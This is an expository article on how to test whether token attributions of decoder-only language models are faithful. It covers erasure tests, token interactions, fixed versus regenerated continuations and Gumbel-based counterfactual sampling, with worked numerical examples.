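# Testing whether explanations of decoder-only language models are faithful when tokens depend on one another

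## What a faithful explanation is and how it is tested

An attribution explains a language model's output by scoring each input token (a word or a piece of a word) by how much it contributed. It is faithful when its scores accurately reflect what the model computed. The usual test is to remove the highest-scoring tokens and see how much the output changes. Researchers developed this test mainly on models that fill gaps in a text. Most language models today instead write text one token at a time, and removing a token from their input also changes how they process every token after it, which makes the test's result hard to interpret.

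People act on attributions, so errors in them can lead to bad decisions. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that screens job applications. An attribution that puts heavy weight on the word "Woman" in "Member of Woman's Chess Club" points to a potentially harmful bias without anyone having to collect data on the applicants' gender. If the attribution is wrong, an auditor may clear a biased model or search for a bias that isn't there.

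### How the two kinds of model work

Given some text, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its fixed vocabulary. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The higher a token's logit relative to the others, the more probable the token.

A transformer is a neural network in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions. In a decoder-only transformer, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The model is trained to predict the next token. At every position in real text, it computes probabilities for the next token, and training adjusts its parameters to make the actual next token more probable.

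To write, the model repeats the same computation. Call the prompt x and the continuation y, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T. The model picks y₁ from the probabilities it computes for x, appends it to the text, picks y₂ given both x and y₁, and carries on. The probability of the whole continuation is therefore a product:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Logarithms turn the product into a sum, which is easier to work with:

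log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on the text before it. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model continues with "Paris" at probability 0.9, then a full stop at probability 0.6. The continuation has probability 0.54 and log-probability −0.11 − 0.51 = −0.62. "Paris" affects both terms of this sum, first as the predicted token and then as part of the context for predicting the full stop. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) identifies this double role as the root of the difficulty in explaining generated text. Because every generated token is both an output and an input, "explaining the output" can mean several different things.

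A masked language model, such as RoBERTa, uses the text on both sides of a position. During training, a special mask token hides some of the words and the model learns to predict them, so it is trained on some input with missing information. Ordinary next-token training doesn't give a decoder-only model such input, because the training text has no words removed.

### Computing the scores

Formally, as Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes it, an attribution for an input of n tokens is a list a = (a₁, …, aₙ) of real numbers, where aᵢ estimates the importance of token i to the model's prediction. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, sort the methods for producing such a list into four families:

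- Gradient methods differentiate the output with respect to each token's embedding (the vector that represents the token inside the model), on the idea that a token matters if a tiny change in its embedding moves the output a lot.
- Occlusion methods, also called perturbation methods, remove or mask tokens and record the change in the output. The simplest is leave-one-out, which does this one token at a time.
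- Surrogate methods fit a simple model to the complicated one in the neighbourhood of one input. KernelSHAP, for instance, runs the model on many randomly perturbed copies of the input and takes its scores from the weights of a linear fit.
- Decomposition methods split the overall importance into a sum of contributions from the individual tokens.

These methods often give different results for the same model and input. When two results conflict about what removing a token would do, at most one can be right, and the scores alone don't show which.

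### Faithful and plausible

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning process. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that judging an explanation by whether it looks right confuses faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. For example, an attribution that highlights a comma in a glowing film review seems less plausible than one that highlights "superb", but it is the faithful one if the model relied on the comma.

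Their example of the danger is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation of the prediction. If the judge takes the explanation to be the model's real reasoning, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence in the prediction.

Testing whether explanations help people do their jobs does not show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight was random. Sun therefore treats usefulness, or utility, as a third quality alongside plausibility and faithfulness.

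Jacovi and Goldberg draw two rules from this for designing tests. A test should not rely on human judgement of an explanation's quality, because a person who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. Nor should it use human-provided correct answers, because one should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. They also expect every explanation to fail on some input, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. A test should therefore measure how faithful a method is on particular models and inputs.

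### The erasure test and its weakness

No one knows the true attributions, so tests of faithfulness rely on proxies. The most common is the erasure test, which removes the tokens the attribution ranks highest (the top 10%, say), runs the model again and records how much the output changes. It then removes the next 10%, and so on until no tokens are left. For comparison, the same test is run with tokens removed at random. If the output deteriorates faster under the attribution's ranking than under the random one, the attribution has identified tokens that affect the model's output. A reverse version removes the lowest-ranked tokens, which should change the output little. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are two standard scores based on these ideas.

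The test has a serious weakness. The output may drop because the token is missing or because the remaining text is unlike anything in the model's training data. Researchers call such text an out-of-distribution input, and the model has to extrapolate to handle it.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) demonstrate the second cause in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*. They took RoBERTa models that had been fine-tuned in the ordinary way (trained further on one task, here classification) and masked every token of the input, which left only the length of the text as information. A model with so little information should do about as well as always guessing the most frequent class, but the fine-tuned models did worse. Lost information cannot explain a score below that baseline, so the unusual input must have pushed the models towards wrong answers.

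RoBERTa is a favourable case because masked models are originally trained on text with mask tokens, usually at a rate of 12% or 15%. For models that predict the next token, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh doubt that removing tokens tests the attribution at all; it may only test how robust the model is to unnatural text. Comparing the results with random removal helps somewhat, since random removal also makes the text unnatural. But an attribution does not select tokens at random, and removing all the nouns, for example, may make the text more unnatural than removing random words.

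Leave-one-out and KernelSHAP have the same weakness because they also score tokens by removing them. If the model cannot handle missing tokens, the scores may reflect its reaction to unusual input. If the erasure test removes tokens in the same way, the explanation and the test can agree because they share an error.

Jacovi and Goldberg identify, without endorsing, a further underlying assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. A list with one score per token cannot show that two tokens matter only together. Sun gives an example from fact-checking in which the name "Rodney" occurs in both the claim and the evidence. The match between the two occurrences supports the verdict, and separate scores for each do not capture that match.

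### Agreement and validity

A definition from 2026 separates these problems. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, writing as a team at the company Guide Labs, start from a formula for input attribution. Let ℓ_y(x) be the logit of output token y on the full input x, and let ℓ_y(x∖i) be the logit of the same token after a baseline that stands for absence has replaced token i. The score of token i is the difference:

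αᵢ = ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_y(x∖i)

They then call an attribution faithful, with respect to a given model, family of interventions (the allowed changes) and tolerance ξ, if it meets two conditions. The first is agreement, which requires that |Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ, where Δ is the observed change in the logit after an intervention and Δ̂ is the change that the scores predict. The second is validity, which requires that the interventions belong to a family that training supports, meaning that the model's training included the altered inputs or explicitly prepared the model for them.

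In an invented example, the logit of "Paris" is 14 on the full prompt, 9 with "France" replaced and 11 with "capital" replaced. The leave-one-out scores are 5 for "France" and 3 for "capital". They agree with the effects of single replacements by definition, because each score is the effect of replacing that token. Agreement can fail only when both tokens are replaced at once. If the scores are read as additive, they imply that the logit falls by 8. If it falls by only 6, the attribution is off by 2, and whether it passes depends on ξ. For leave-one-out scores, agreement therefore largely tests whether tokens depend on one another.

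Either condition can hold without the other. A leave-one-out score that uses a vector of zeros as its baseline can exactly predict the effect of inserting zeros and still fail validity, because the model never learned to treat zeros as a missing word. A gradient score can fail agreement even on a model that handles missing words well, because a gradient describes the response to a tiny change and removing a word is a large one. Interpreting a test result for a decoder-only model therefore requires checking both whether the scores predicted the effect of the change and whether the model could handle the changed input.

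Most other authors define faithfulness less formally, usually with some version of Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, that the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. Lyu and colleagues, quoted in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023), concede that this description is loose and that people often define faithfulness ad hoc, by whichever metric they use. The same paper objects that existing tests of explanations written in words look only at outputs, not at the weights and circuits that produced them, so they measure consistency rather than faithfulness. This objection applies less to the Guide Labs definition of input attribution, because its scores are meant to describe only the effect of an input on an output.

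Guide Labs has an interest in this definition because it builds models to satisfy it, including Steerling-8B, whose training includes masked tokens. The validity condition also rules out much of what people do with ordinary models. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a model's being interpretable by design is a claim that needs the same testing as any other, and that applies here. Still, the validity condition may be achievable for ordinary decoder-only models. Replacing a word with another that keeps the sentence fluent arguably produces the kind of text the model trained on, though the test then measures the difference between two words rather than the effect of a word's absence.

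One older remedy for strange inputs is to remove the tokens from the training data and retrain the model, so that it learns to handle texts with gaps. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar object that this takes a lot of computation and, more importantly, produces a different model. A test on the retrained model is weak evidence about an explanation of the model in use. Faithfulness is *model-based* when one measures it using only the deployed model and changed inputs that its training prepared it for. A faithfulness measurable model is one whose training makes this possible by including texts with tokens removed. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar achieved this for masked models through masked fine-tuning. They left decoder-only models, which they expected to be harder, to future work.

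To test an explanation of a decoder-only model, the tester first chooses the output to explain, because the meaning of a score depends on whether it explains a single token or a whole continuation, and whether that continuation is kept fixed or generated again. The next choice is how to remove a token, which affects the attribution as much as the test. A tester who controls the model's training can then train it to handle that kind of removal, but otherwise has to choose one the model already handles. If the output is longer than one token, the prompt may influence later tokens through earlier generated ones, and the tester has to trace that influence. The tester then scores the explanation against a baseline tested with the same removals.

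## How changing one token changes the reading of later tokens

A transformer keeps a vector, called a state, for every position in the text, and each layer updates all of these states. Before the first layer, a position's state represents only its own token and its place in the text. By the last layer, it also holds information from other tokens. A decoder-only model computes its probabilities for the next token from the state at the last position. Information moves between positions only through attention, so attention determines which states a changed token can alter.

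### Which states a change can reach

In each layer, a position computes a score for every position it can read, including itself. The softmax function converts these scores into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one. The position then uses these weights to average vectors computed from the states it reads, and adds the average to its own state. Finally, a small network transforms each state separately.

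In a decoder-only model, each position gives zero attention weight to later positions. Replacing the token at position i therefore leaves every state before i unchanged, while every state from i on may change. The positions before i still hold the same tokens and attend only to themselves and earlier positions, so their states after the first layer are the same. The second layer starts from those unchanged states, so its outputs before i are also the same, and this continues through the last layer.

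A change at position i can reach a later position directly, when that position attends to i, or indirectly, through a position in between that attended to i in an earlier layer. If each layer either keeps information at its current position or moves it to a later one, a 12-layer model has 364 routes from a token to the position three places later, only 12 of them direct. An erasure test measures the combined effect of all the routes, direct and indirect.

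The layer at which a token's state takes in context also matters. *Racing Thoughts* (2024) proposes that some errors of language models occur because this happens too late. In the prompt "The river bank flooded. Does it lend money?", the state at "bank" has to include information from "river" before the tokens of the question use that state. If the information is added later, it no longer affects the answer. The paper offers correlational and causal evidence for this hypothesis. If the hypothesis is right, a faithful attribution would sometimes give "river" a low score, even though the word looks relevant to a person.

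Word order also limits which states a change can affect. In "river bank", replacing "river" with "savings" can alter the state at "bank", because "bank" comes later. In "the bank beside the river", the same replacement cannot alter the state at "bank". In a bidirectional model such as RoBERTa, which attends to tokens on both sides, it can alter that state in both phrases. A decoder can still resolve which kind of bank the second phrase means, but only at "river" or later, where it can attend back to the state at "bank".

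*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) demonstrates this limit and a way around it. When two sentences begin alike and end differently, a decoder's states for the shared beginning are identical, because each state depends only on that token and the ones before it. The researchers then gave Mistral-7B each text twice in a row. In the second copy, the states for the beginning carried information about the ending, because the model could attend to the ending in the first copy. Whether changing a token can affect the reading of other words therefore depends on the token's position and on whether the prompt repeats those words after it.

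### Removal changes the weights and positions of other tokens

Attention weights add up to one, so removing a token raises the weights of the others even if their scores stay the same. The softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Without the first token, the remaining scores of 1 and 0 give weights of 0.731 and 0.269, so both weights have almost tripled. In later layers the scores change too, because the model computes them from states that the removal has altered.

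Suppose the three tokens have values of +1, −1 and 0, and the output is their weighted average. With all three tokens, the output is 0.665 − 0.245 = 0.420. Without the first, it is −0.731, a drop of 1.151. The first token's own contribution accounts for 0.665 of that drop, and the extra weight on the second token accounts for the other 0.486.

Some attributions leave out this second part. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) splits a decoder's final state exactly into one contribution per input token plus a remainder. It scores each input token by how far the log-probability of the next token falls when that input token's contribution is subtracted. Because this approach keeps the attention weights from the full input, it would assign 0.665 to the first token in the example, while an erasure test,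 which runs the model again, finds 1.151. The decomposition describes the original computation exactly, but it need not predict what happens when a token is removed.

Deleting a token also moves every later token one place earlier. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a position vector to each token's vector, so every later token enters the first layer with a different vector. Other models encode the distance between tokens instead, so later tokens keep their distances from one another but move one place closer to the tokens before the deleted one. Replacing the token avoids this shift, but the replacement itself receives some of the later tokens' attention.

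### Why one score per token cannot describe "not good"

Suppose a model scores how positive a text is. It gives −2 to "not good", +2 to "good", −1 to "not" and 0 to an empty text. How much did each word contribute to the −2?

Under leave-one-out, removing "not" moves the score from −2 to +2, so "not" gets −4. Removing "good" moves it from −2 to −1, so "good" gets −1. Each value is correct for its own removal, but they sum to −5, while removing both words changes the score by only 2.

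KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which are calculated by adding the words one at a time to an empty text, recording how much each word changes the score, and averaging over all possible orders. If "not" comes first, it contributes −1 and "good" then contributes −1. If "good" comes first, it contributes +2 and "not" then contributes −4. The averages are −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good", which add up to the phrase's score of −2. But the +0.5 is misleading as a guide to removal. A reader would expect the phrase to be less positive without "good", but removing the word raises the score from −2 to −1.

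Leave-one-out and Shapley values give different scores because they assign the interaction between "not" and "good" differently. The model's score is the sum of −1 if "not" is present, 2 if "good" is present, and −3 if both are. Leave-one-out assigns the full −3 to each word, giving −1 − 3 = −4 for "not" and 2 − 3 = −1 for "good". Shapley values assign half to each, giving −2.5 and +0.5. The −3 can't be recovered from either list of scores alone.

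Other scores would not solve the problem. To predict all three possible removals, the scores would have to be −4 for "not" and −1 for "good" but add up to −2, when their sum is −5. The scores with the smallest maximum error are −3 and 0, which get every removal wrong by 1. No additive attribution of this phrase can therefore meet the agreement condition with a tolerance below 1, even if the model handles every shortened text perfectly.

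One could report the −3 as a separate score for the pair, but a 100-token prompt has 4,950 pairs, and some effects depend on three or more tokens.

In *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) trace a problem more general than negation to the softmax. They generated texts from ten words with fixed weights and drew a positive or negative label for each text according to the sum of its weights. They then trained transformers, including BERT and GPT-2, on these labels and tested them on the word "perfect" repeated several times. Under the true rule, each repetition should have raised the output by the same amount, but the output hardly changed. Attention averages its input vectors, and the average of identical vectors is the same for two copies as for ten. Their proof that transformers can represent only trivial additive rules ignores position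 information, but the models in the experiment had that information and still failed.

Leemann and colleagues propose giving each token two scores, a value and an importance. The predicted output is the average of the values, weighted by a softmax over the importances. When they removed up to ten random tokens from a sentence, this method predicted the new outputs with up to 70% less error than the next best one. In a deletion test of how well it ranked tokens, it tied with SHAP on average, and SHAP did slightly better on GPT-2.

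Two scores per token are still not enough for "not good". The values must be −1 for "not" and +2 for "good" to match the single words. Any weighted average of those lies between −1 and +2, so the method can never produce the −2 needed for "not good". It captures how tokens compete for attention, but not how "not" changes what the model computes at "good".

### Different prompts almost always give different states

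*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2026) proves that the effects of changing a token in a decoder-only transformer's prompt almost never cancel out exactly before the last position. The theorem assumes smooth components, random initial parameters and a finite number of ordinary gradient-descent steps. Under these assumptions, any two different prompts produce different states at the last token with probability one.

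The proof treats the squared distance between the two states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is smooth enough that it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of parameter values that a random draw has probability zero of landing in. A single parameter setting that gives the two prompts different states rules out the first case. When the prompts first differ before the last position, Nikolaou and colleagues construct such a setting by making the last position attend almost entirely to the position of that first difference. They then show that training does not move the parameters into the probability-zero set.

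They also searched 100,000 prompts, or about five billion pairs, for exceptions and found no two prompts with the same last-token state in any model they tested. Two states counted as equal if they were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

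The theorem doesn't account for the rounding that real computers do. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) tested Llama-3 and Qwen models and found no identical states at full precision or with internal values rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. For the pairs of prompts that were hardest to separate, the distance per changed token shrank as the context grew. Changing one token in a long prompt may therefore move the last state very little.

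Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the theorem from states to outputs, showing that different prompts almost surely give different next-token probabilities as well. Neither theorem gives a size for the difference. Adding a comma may change a probability only in the tenth decimal place. A test that counted any change, however small, would mark every token in every prompt as important.

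The size of a change in the state also doesn't show how much it matters, because the output can be more sensitive in some directions than in others. In *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, Bell (2026) took the state halfway through Mistral-7B and two 14-billion-parameter models and deleted the part along the 128 directions with the largest gradients. This changed the next-token probabilities by only 0.06 to 0.20 nats, a unit of difference between probability distributions where zero means no difference. Deleting everything except that part changed them by 5 to 10 nats.

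Bell cautions that the small-change approximation behind this use of gradients does not cover deletions this large, which may explain why the model could do without the directions with the largest gradients. The pattern also reversed on GPT-2, and the directions for the larger models came from only 200 samples and were unstable. The experiment is better evidence that a state can change substantially with little effect on the output than evidence of which changes are harmless.

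### Three effects of a changed token

With x for the prompt and y for its continuation, as before, call the changed prompt x′. The change can have three effects, and tests of faithfulness differ in which of them they measure:

- Changed internal states. The states at and after the changed position differ from those for x. Some difference is almost certain, so finding one says little about importance.
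- Changed probabilities for a given continuation. The tester leaves y in place and compares log p(y | x′) with log p(y | x). The difference is a single number, even for a long continuation.
- A different continuation. The model writes again from x′ and produces some other text y′.

A large change in a token's probability may not change the text. If the model always picks the most probable token, it still writes "Paris" as long as "Paris" remains the most probable. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, a small change can switch which one the model picks, and all the text after it may then differ too. If the model instead picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, two runs on the same prompt can produce different texts, so a different continuation is not enough to show that the changed token mattered.

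*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) points out that a prompt token can affect a later prediction directly or through the tokens generated in between. Keeping those generated tokens fixed blocks only the part of the indirect influence that comes from the model choosing different tokens. Suppose the model has written "Paris" followed by a full stop, and a tester changes "France" in the prompt but keeps "Paris". The hidden state at "Paris" can still change, because "Paris" comes after "France", and the probability of the full stop depends on that state.

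### What is specific to decoder-only models

Tokens depend on one another in every transformer. The proof by Leemann and colleagues covers bidirectional models such as BERT as well as decoders, and the effect of "not good" would be just as hard to divide between its two words in either. A decoder is easier in one respect. Changing token 90 of a 100-token prompt can alter the states at only 11 positions, whereas in a bidirectional model it can alter all 100.

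In a decoder-only model, the state at each position depends only on the tokens up to and including that position, so changing an early token can alter more states than changing a late one. In a 100-token input, for example, changing token 10 can alter the states at 91 positions. This doesn't make early tokens more important to the output. Two tokens can have the same effect on the output even if removing one alters many more states than removing the other.

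The lack of training on missing tokens is more specific to decoders. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs attribute it to left-to-right prediction. Their own model, Steerling-8B, attends in both directions within a block of text but only backwards between blocks, yet its masked training still exposes it to missing tokens. The training objective therefore seems to matter more than the direction of attention. An ordinary decoder is trained to predict each token without seeing what comes next, so a passage with its end cut off is a familiar kind of input. A passage with a gap in the middle usually is not.

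Decoder-only models and some other designs generate text autoregressively, so each output token becomes part of the input for later ones. Many translation models, for instance, process the source sentence in both directions and then generate the translation one token at a time. Decoder-only models don't always feed their outputs back in. When Leemann and colleagues used GPT-2 as a classifier, it produced a single label, so changing a token could not alter a continuation.

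## Choose the output to explain and whether to regenerate it

Before scoring any prompt token, a tester has to decide which output the scores should explain. Each of the four common choices suits a different question:

- One next token. How much did this prompt token raise the score of the token the model wrote next?
- One token against an alternative. Why did the model write this token rather than that one?
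- The whole original continuation. How much did this prompt token raise the probability of exactly the text the model wrote?
- The final answer after regeneration. How much more often does the model reach this answer with the prompt token than without it?

The first three require only the probabilities of tokens that already exist, while the last requires the model to generate new text from the changed prompt, usually many times.

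### One token against an alternative

GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) found that ordinary gradient scores usually give the most weight to the last word before the prediction, which here is "from". That word matters because the verb after it must end in "-ing". But "crying" and "walking" also end in "-ing", so the scores don't explain why GPT-2 predicted "barking" instead.

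Their contrastive score compares the written token y with an alternative f, which they call the foil. In its occlusion version, the score of prompt token i is

[ℓ_y(x) − ℓ_f(x)] − [ℓ_y(x∖i) − ℓ_f(x∖i)]

where ℓ is a logit and x∖i is the prompt without token i, as before. Suppose "barking" has a logit of 12 and "crying" a logit of 9, and both have a logit of 8 once "dog" is gone. The contrastive score of "dog" is then 3 − 0 = 3. In the examples that Yin and Neubig give, "dog" favours "barking" over "crying", and "stop" favours "barking" over "walking".

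The difference between two logits, ℓ_y − ℓ_f, equals log(p_y / p_f), the log-odds of one token against the other, because the softmax divides both tokens' exponentiated logits by the same total. In the invented example, "barking" is about 20 times as probable as "crying" with "dog" in the prompt, and equally probable without it. A single logit can't be interpreted this way, because lowering every logit by 3 changes no probability. If removing a token has this effect, a score that uses one logit, like the Guide Labs formula, gives the removed token a 3, while the contrastive score gives it 0.

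Yin and Neubig tested the idea on sentences where grammar dictates the next word. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" requires the plural pronoun "themselves". With GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked the words that determine the prediction higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always do better than random ones. The advantage of contrastive scores was usually larger when the determining word was further from the predicted word.

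They also asked ten graduate students to guess which of two tokens GPT-2 had preferred. Across 4,000 guesses, the students were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation, 63.1% or 64.0% with an ordinary one, and 64.6% or 65.6% with a contrastive one. On sentences where GPT-2 had chosen the wrong word, they were right at most 52.3% of the time with any of the explanations.

The grammar test measures plausibility and the guessing test measures usefulness, so neither shows that the scores are faithful. The occlusion version also fails the validity condition because it replaces a token's embedding with zeros. The main reason to use contrastive targets is therefore that they make the question clearer, and the evidence that they are more faithful is a much weaker reason.

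The tester still has to choose the foil. In a screening decision the choice is obvious, since the alternative to "reject" is "accept". In open-ended text there are tens of thousands of candidates, although a single run without token i gives the logits for all of them.

### Fixed and regenerated continuations

When the output is longer than one token, the tester also has to decide what happens to the text between the prompt and the answer. Suppose a model screens job applicants. The prompt contains a first name, either John (a) or Mary (a′). The model writes a remark, either favourable (b) or unfavourable (b′), and then recommends an interview (c) or not. For simplicity, treat each of these as one token, with the following invented probabilities:

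| Name | Remark | Probability of the remark | Probability of an interview after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| John (a) | favourable (b) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| John (a) | unfavourable (b′) | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mary (a′) | favourable (b) | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Mary (a′) | unfavourable (b′) | 0.8 | 0.1 |

For John, the model wrote a favourable remark and recommended an interview. How much did the name matter?

One tester changes John to Mary and keeps the favourable remark. This is a fixed continuation, and the probability of an interview falls by

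0.8 − 0.7 = 0.10

Another tester changes the name and lets the model write a new remark. To get the probability of an interview, one has to average over both possible remarks:

- John: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75
- Mary: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22

With a regenerated continuation, the effect of the name is therefore 0.53.

A third tester scores the whole original text, the favourable remark and the recommendation together. Its log-probability falls by

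log(0.9 / 0.2) + log(0.8 / 0.7) = 1.504 + 0.134 = 1.638

All three results are correct. An auditor who wants to know whether the model reduces women's chances of an interview needs the 0.53, because the 0.10 would make the bias look about a fifth of its real size. But if a human recruiter wrote the remarks and the model only made the recommendation, the 0.10 would be the right figure for applicants with favourable remarks. The 1.64 measures how strongly the name favoured this exact text. Since 1.50 of it comes from the remark, it would be a poor explanation of the recommendation.

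The effect of changing the name with a fixed continuation also depends on which continuation the tester fixes. With the unfavourable remark, changing the name lowers the probability of an interview by 0.20 instead of 0.10. Averaged over the remarks the model writes for John, the name's effect is 0.11, which leaves 0.42 of the total for the change in remarks. Averaged over the remarks it writes for Mary, the name's effect is 0.18, which leaves 0.35. As with "not good", the name and the remark interact, so there is no single correct way to divide the total between them.

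ContextCite, which attributes a response to parts of its prompt, scores the original response in this way. Attribution graphs, which trace influence inside the model, also use one fixed text. Fixing the text makes a test repeatable and reduces the compute it needs, but it has three drawbacks when the continuation is long.

The continuation may still contain what the tester removed from the prompt. If it contains "John has led several teams", the model can still use the name there, so the prompt token looks less important than it was.

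Small changes in token probability also compound. If each of 100 tokens becomes 10% less probable, the whole continuation becomes about 38,000 times less probable. The score depends on exact wording, so it would count a loss even if the model reached the same recommendation in other words.

Finally, the old continuation may be unlikely after the changed prompt. The model writes a favourable remark for Mary only a fifth of the time, and a continuation of a hundred tokens can be far less likely than that. The model is then processing text that it would almost never have generated after that prompt, which raises the same doubt about validity as a missing word does.

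Regenerating the text avoids these problems, but the tester then needs a rule for deciding when two differently worded texts give the same answer, and must account for random variation in the output.

### Separating an effect from sampling noise

Because the model picks tokens at random, two runs on John's unchanged application give different interview decisions 37.5% of the time. Comparing one run with each name therefore shows almost nothing about the effect of the name.

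The simplest solution is to run each prompt many times and compare how often the answer appears. With 100 runs per name, the difference of 0.53 has a standard error of 0.06, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Small effects need far more runs. If the true probabilities are near 0.5 and differ by 0.05, it takes about 800 runs per prompt to make the difference twice its standard error. A tester who wants a score for every token of a long prompt needs that many runs for each token.

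Always picking the most probable token removes the randomness but distorts the effect. John would always get an interview and Mary never would, so the effect would be 1 instead of 0.53. If Mary's chance of a favourable remark were 0.6 instead of 0.2, both would always get a favourable remark and the effect would appear to be 0, even though her chance of an interview under sampling would still be 0.29 lower than John's.

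A more economical approach is to reuse the random draws. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, do this with the Gumbel-max trick. At each step, the sampler draws a random number u_v for every token v in the vocabulary from a bell-like, lopsided distribution named after Gumbel. It then picks the token with the largest value of

log p(v) + u_v

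This reproduces the model's probabilities exactly, and all the randomness comes from the numbers u_v, so the choice is deterministic once they are known. The tester can change the text and generate again with the same numbers, so any difference between the outputs comes from the change. In practice the program stores the state of the random number generator at each step, which takes little memory.

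In the screening example with fresh draws, the remark is favourable for John and unfavourable for Mary in 72% of pairs, and the reverse in 2%. With shared draws, the figures are 70% and 0%. Sharing draws leaves the average effect unchanged, but for 100 pairs it reduces the standard error of the effect on interviews from 0.060 to 0.050, about as much as 44% more runs would. With shared draws, the two texts in each pair would also be identical if changing the name had no effect on any probability.

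Chatzi and colleagues took a story about a Captain Lyra, renamed her Maeve in the first sentence, and had Llama 3 8B-Instruct write the rest again. With fresh random draws, the new story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original draws, it followed the original for longer before diverging, and the sad ending became a happy one. The name had affected the story, though a reader would hardly expect it to. Across 4,000 such edits to answers from two models, reusing the original draws kept the new text closer to the original on average.

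They also measured both kinds of effect from the screening example. The model generated census records that listed a person's sex, then other attributes such as marital status and occupation, and then income. To find the direct effect, they changed the sex, kept everything else before income and regenerated from there. To find the total effect, they regenerated everything after the sex. In Llama's 114 records, changing a man to a woman usually left income the same or lowered it, and changing a woman to a man usually left it the same or raised it. The total effect varied more from person to person. Comparing the median incomes of men and women in the original records would not have revealed these effects, because the medians were the same.

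To reuse draws for a text that already exists, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, sample a set of draws that could have produced it. At each position, they first draw the winning total of log-probability and noise, then draw totals for all the other tokens, conditional on staying below it. Subtracting the model's logits from these totals leaves a plausible set of random numbers, which may differ from the actual draws.

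They used the method to compare models, but it also works for comparing prompts. After GPT-2 XL was edited to place the Louvre in Rome, they regenerated continuations of unrelated Wikipedia sentences. The continuations changed by 10–15%, measured by the number of text edits needed to turn one version into the other.

Even with more computing, shared draws cannot establish that this particular applicant would have received an interview under another name. Many sampling procedures give the same probabilities but pair the texts differently, as the fresh and shared draws above do, and we cannot tell from the data which pairing is the true one. The average effect of 0.53 does not depend on the pairing.

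*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that shared Gumbel draws always raise the probability of the token the model first wrote. If John's remark was favourable, Mary's is favourable with probability 0.22 under shared draws, compared with 0.20 overall. The excess disappears when the tester also includes the runs where John's remark was unfavourable. A tester who starts only from texts with an interesting outcome will therefore not measure the average effect.

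### Editing reasoning and cutting what follows

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each step becomes input for the later ones, so a tester who edits step 5 of 10 must choose whether to cut steps 6 to 10, have the model regenerate them, or keep them unchanged.

Early tests often cut the reasoning short. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham and colleagues (2023) is the usual reference for stopping the reasoning early or corrupting it, then checking whether the final answer changes. Stopping early shows what the model would answer with the reasoning so far, but not what a step contributes through the later steps it leads to, because those steps have been removed.

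Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the difference in *Thought Anchors*. They studied 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences. In one test, they interrupted the model after each sentence, made it answer immediately, and repeated this 100 times. They scored each sentence by how much it changed the distribution of answers, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Sentences in which the model carried out calculations scored highest.

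In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first counted four digits for each 6, which would give 20. In sentence 13 it switched to converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. When the researchers had the model answer immediately after sentence 13, the result did not show that the sentence mattered, because the model had not yet done the conversion. When they let the model continue, accuracy rose sharply at that sentence.

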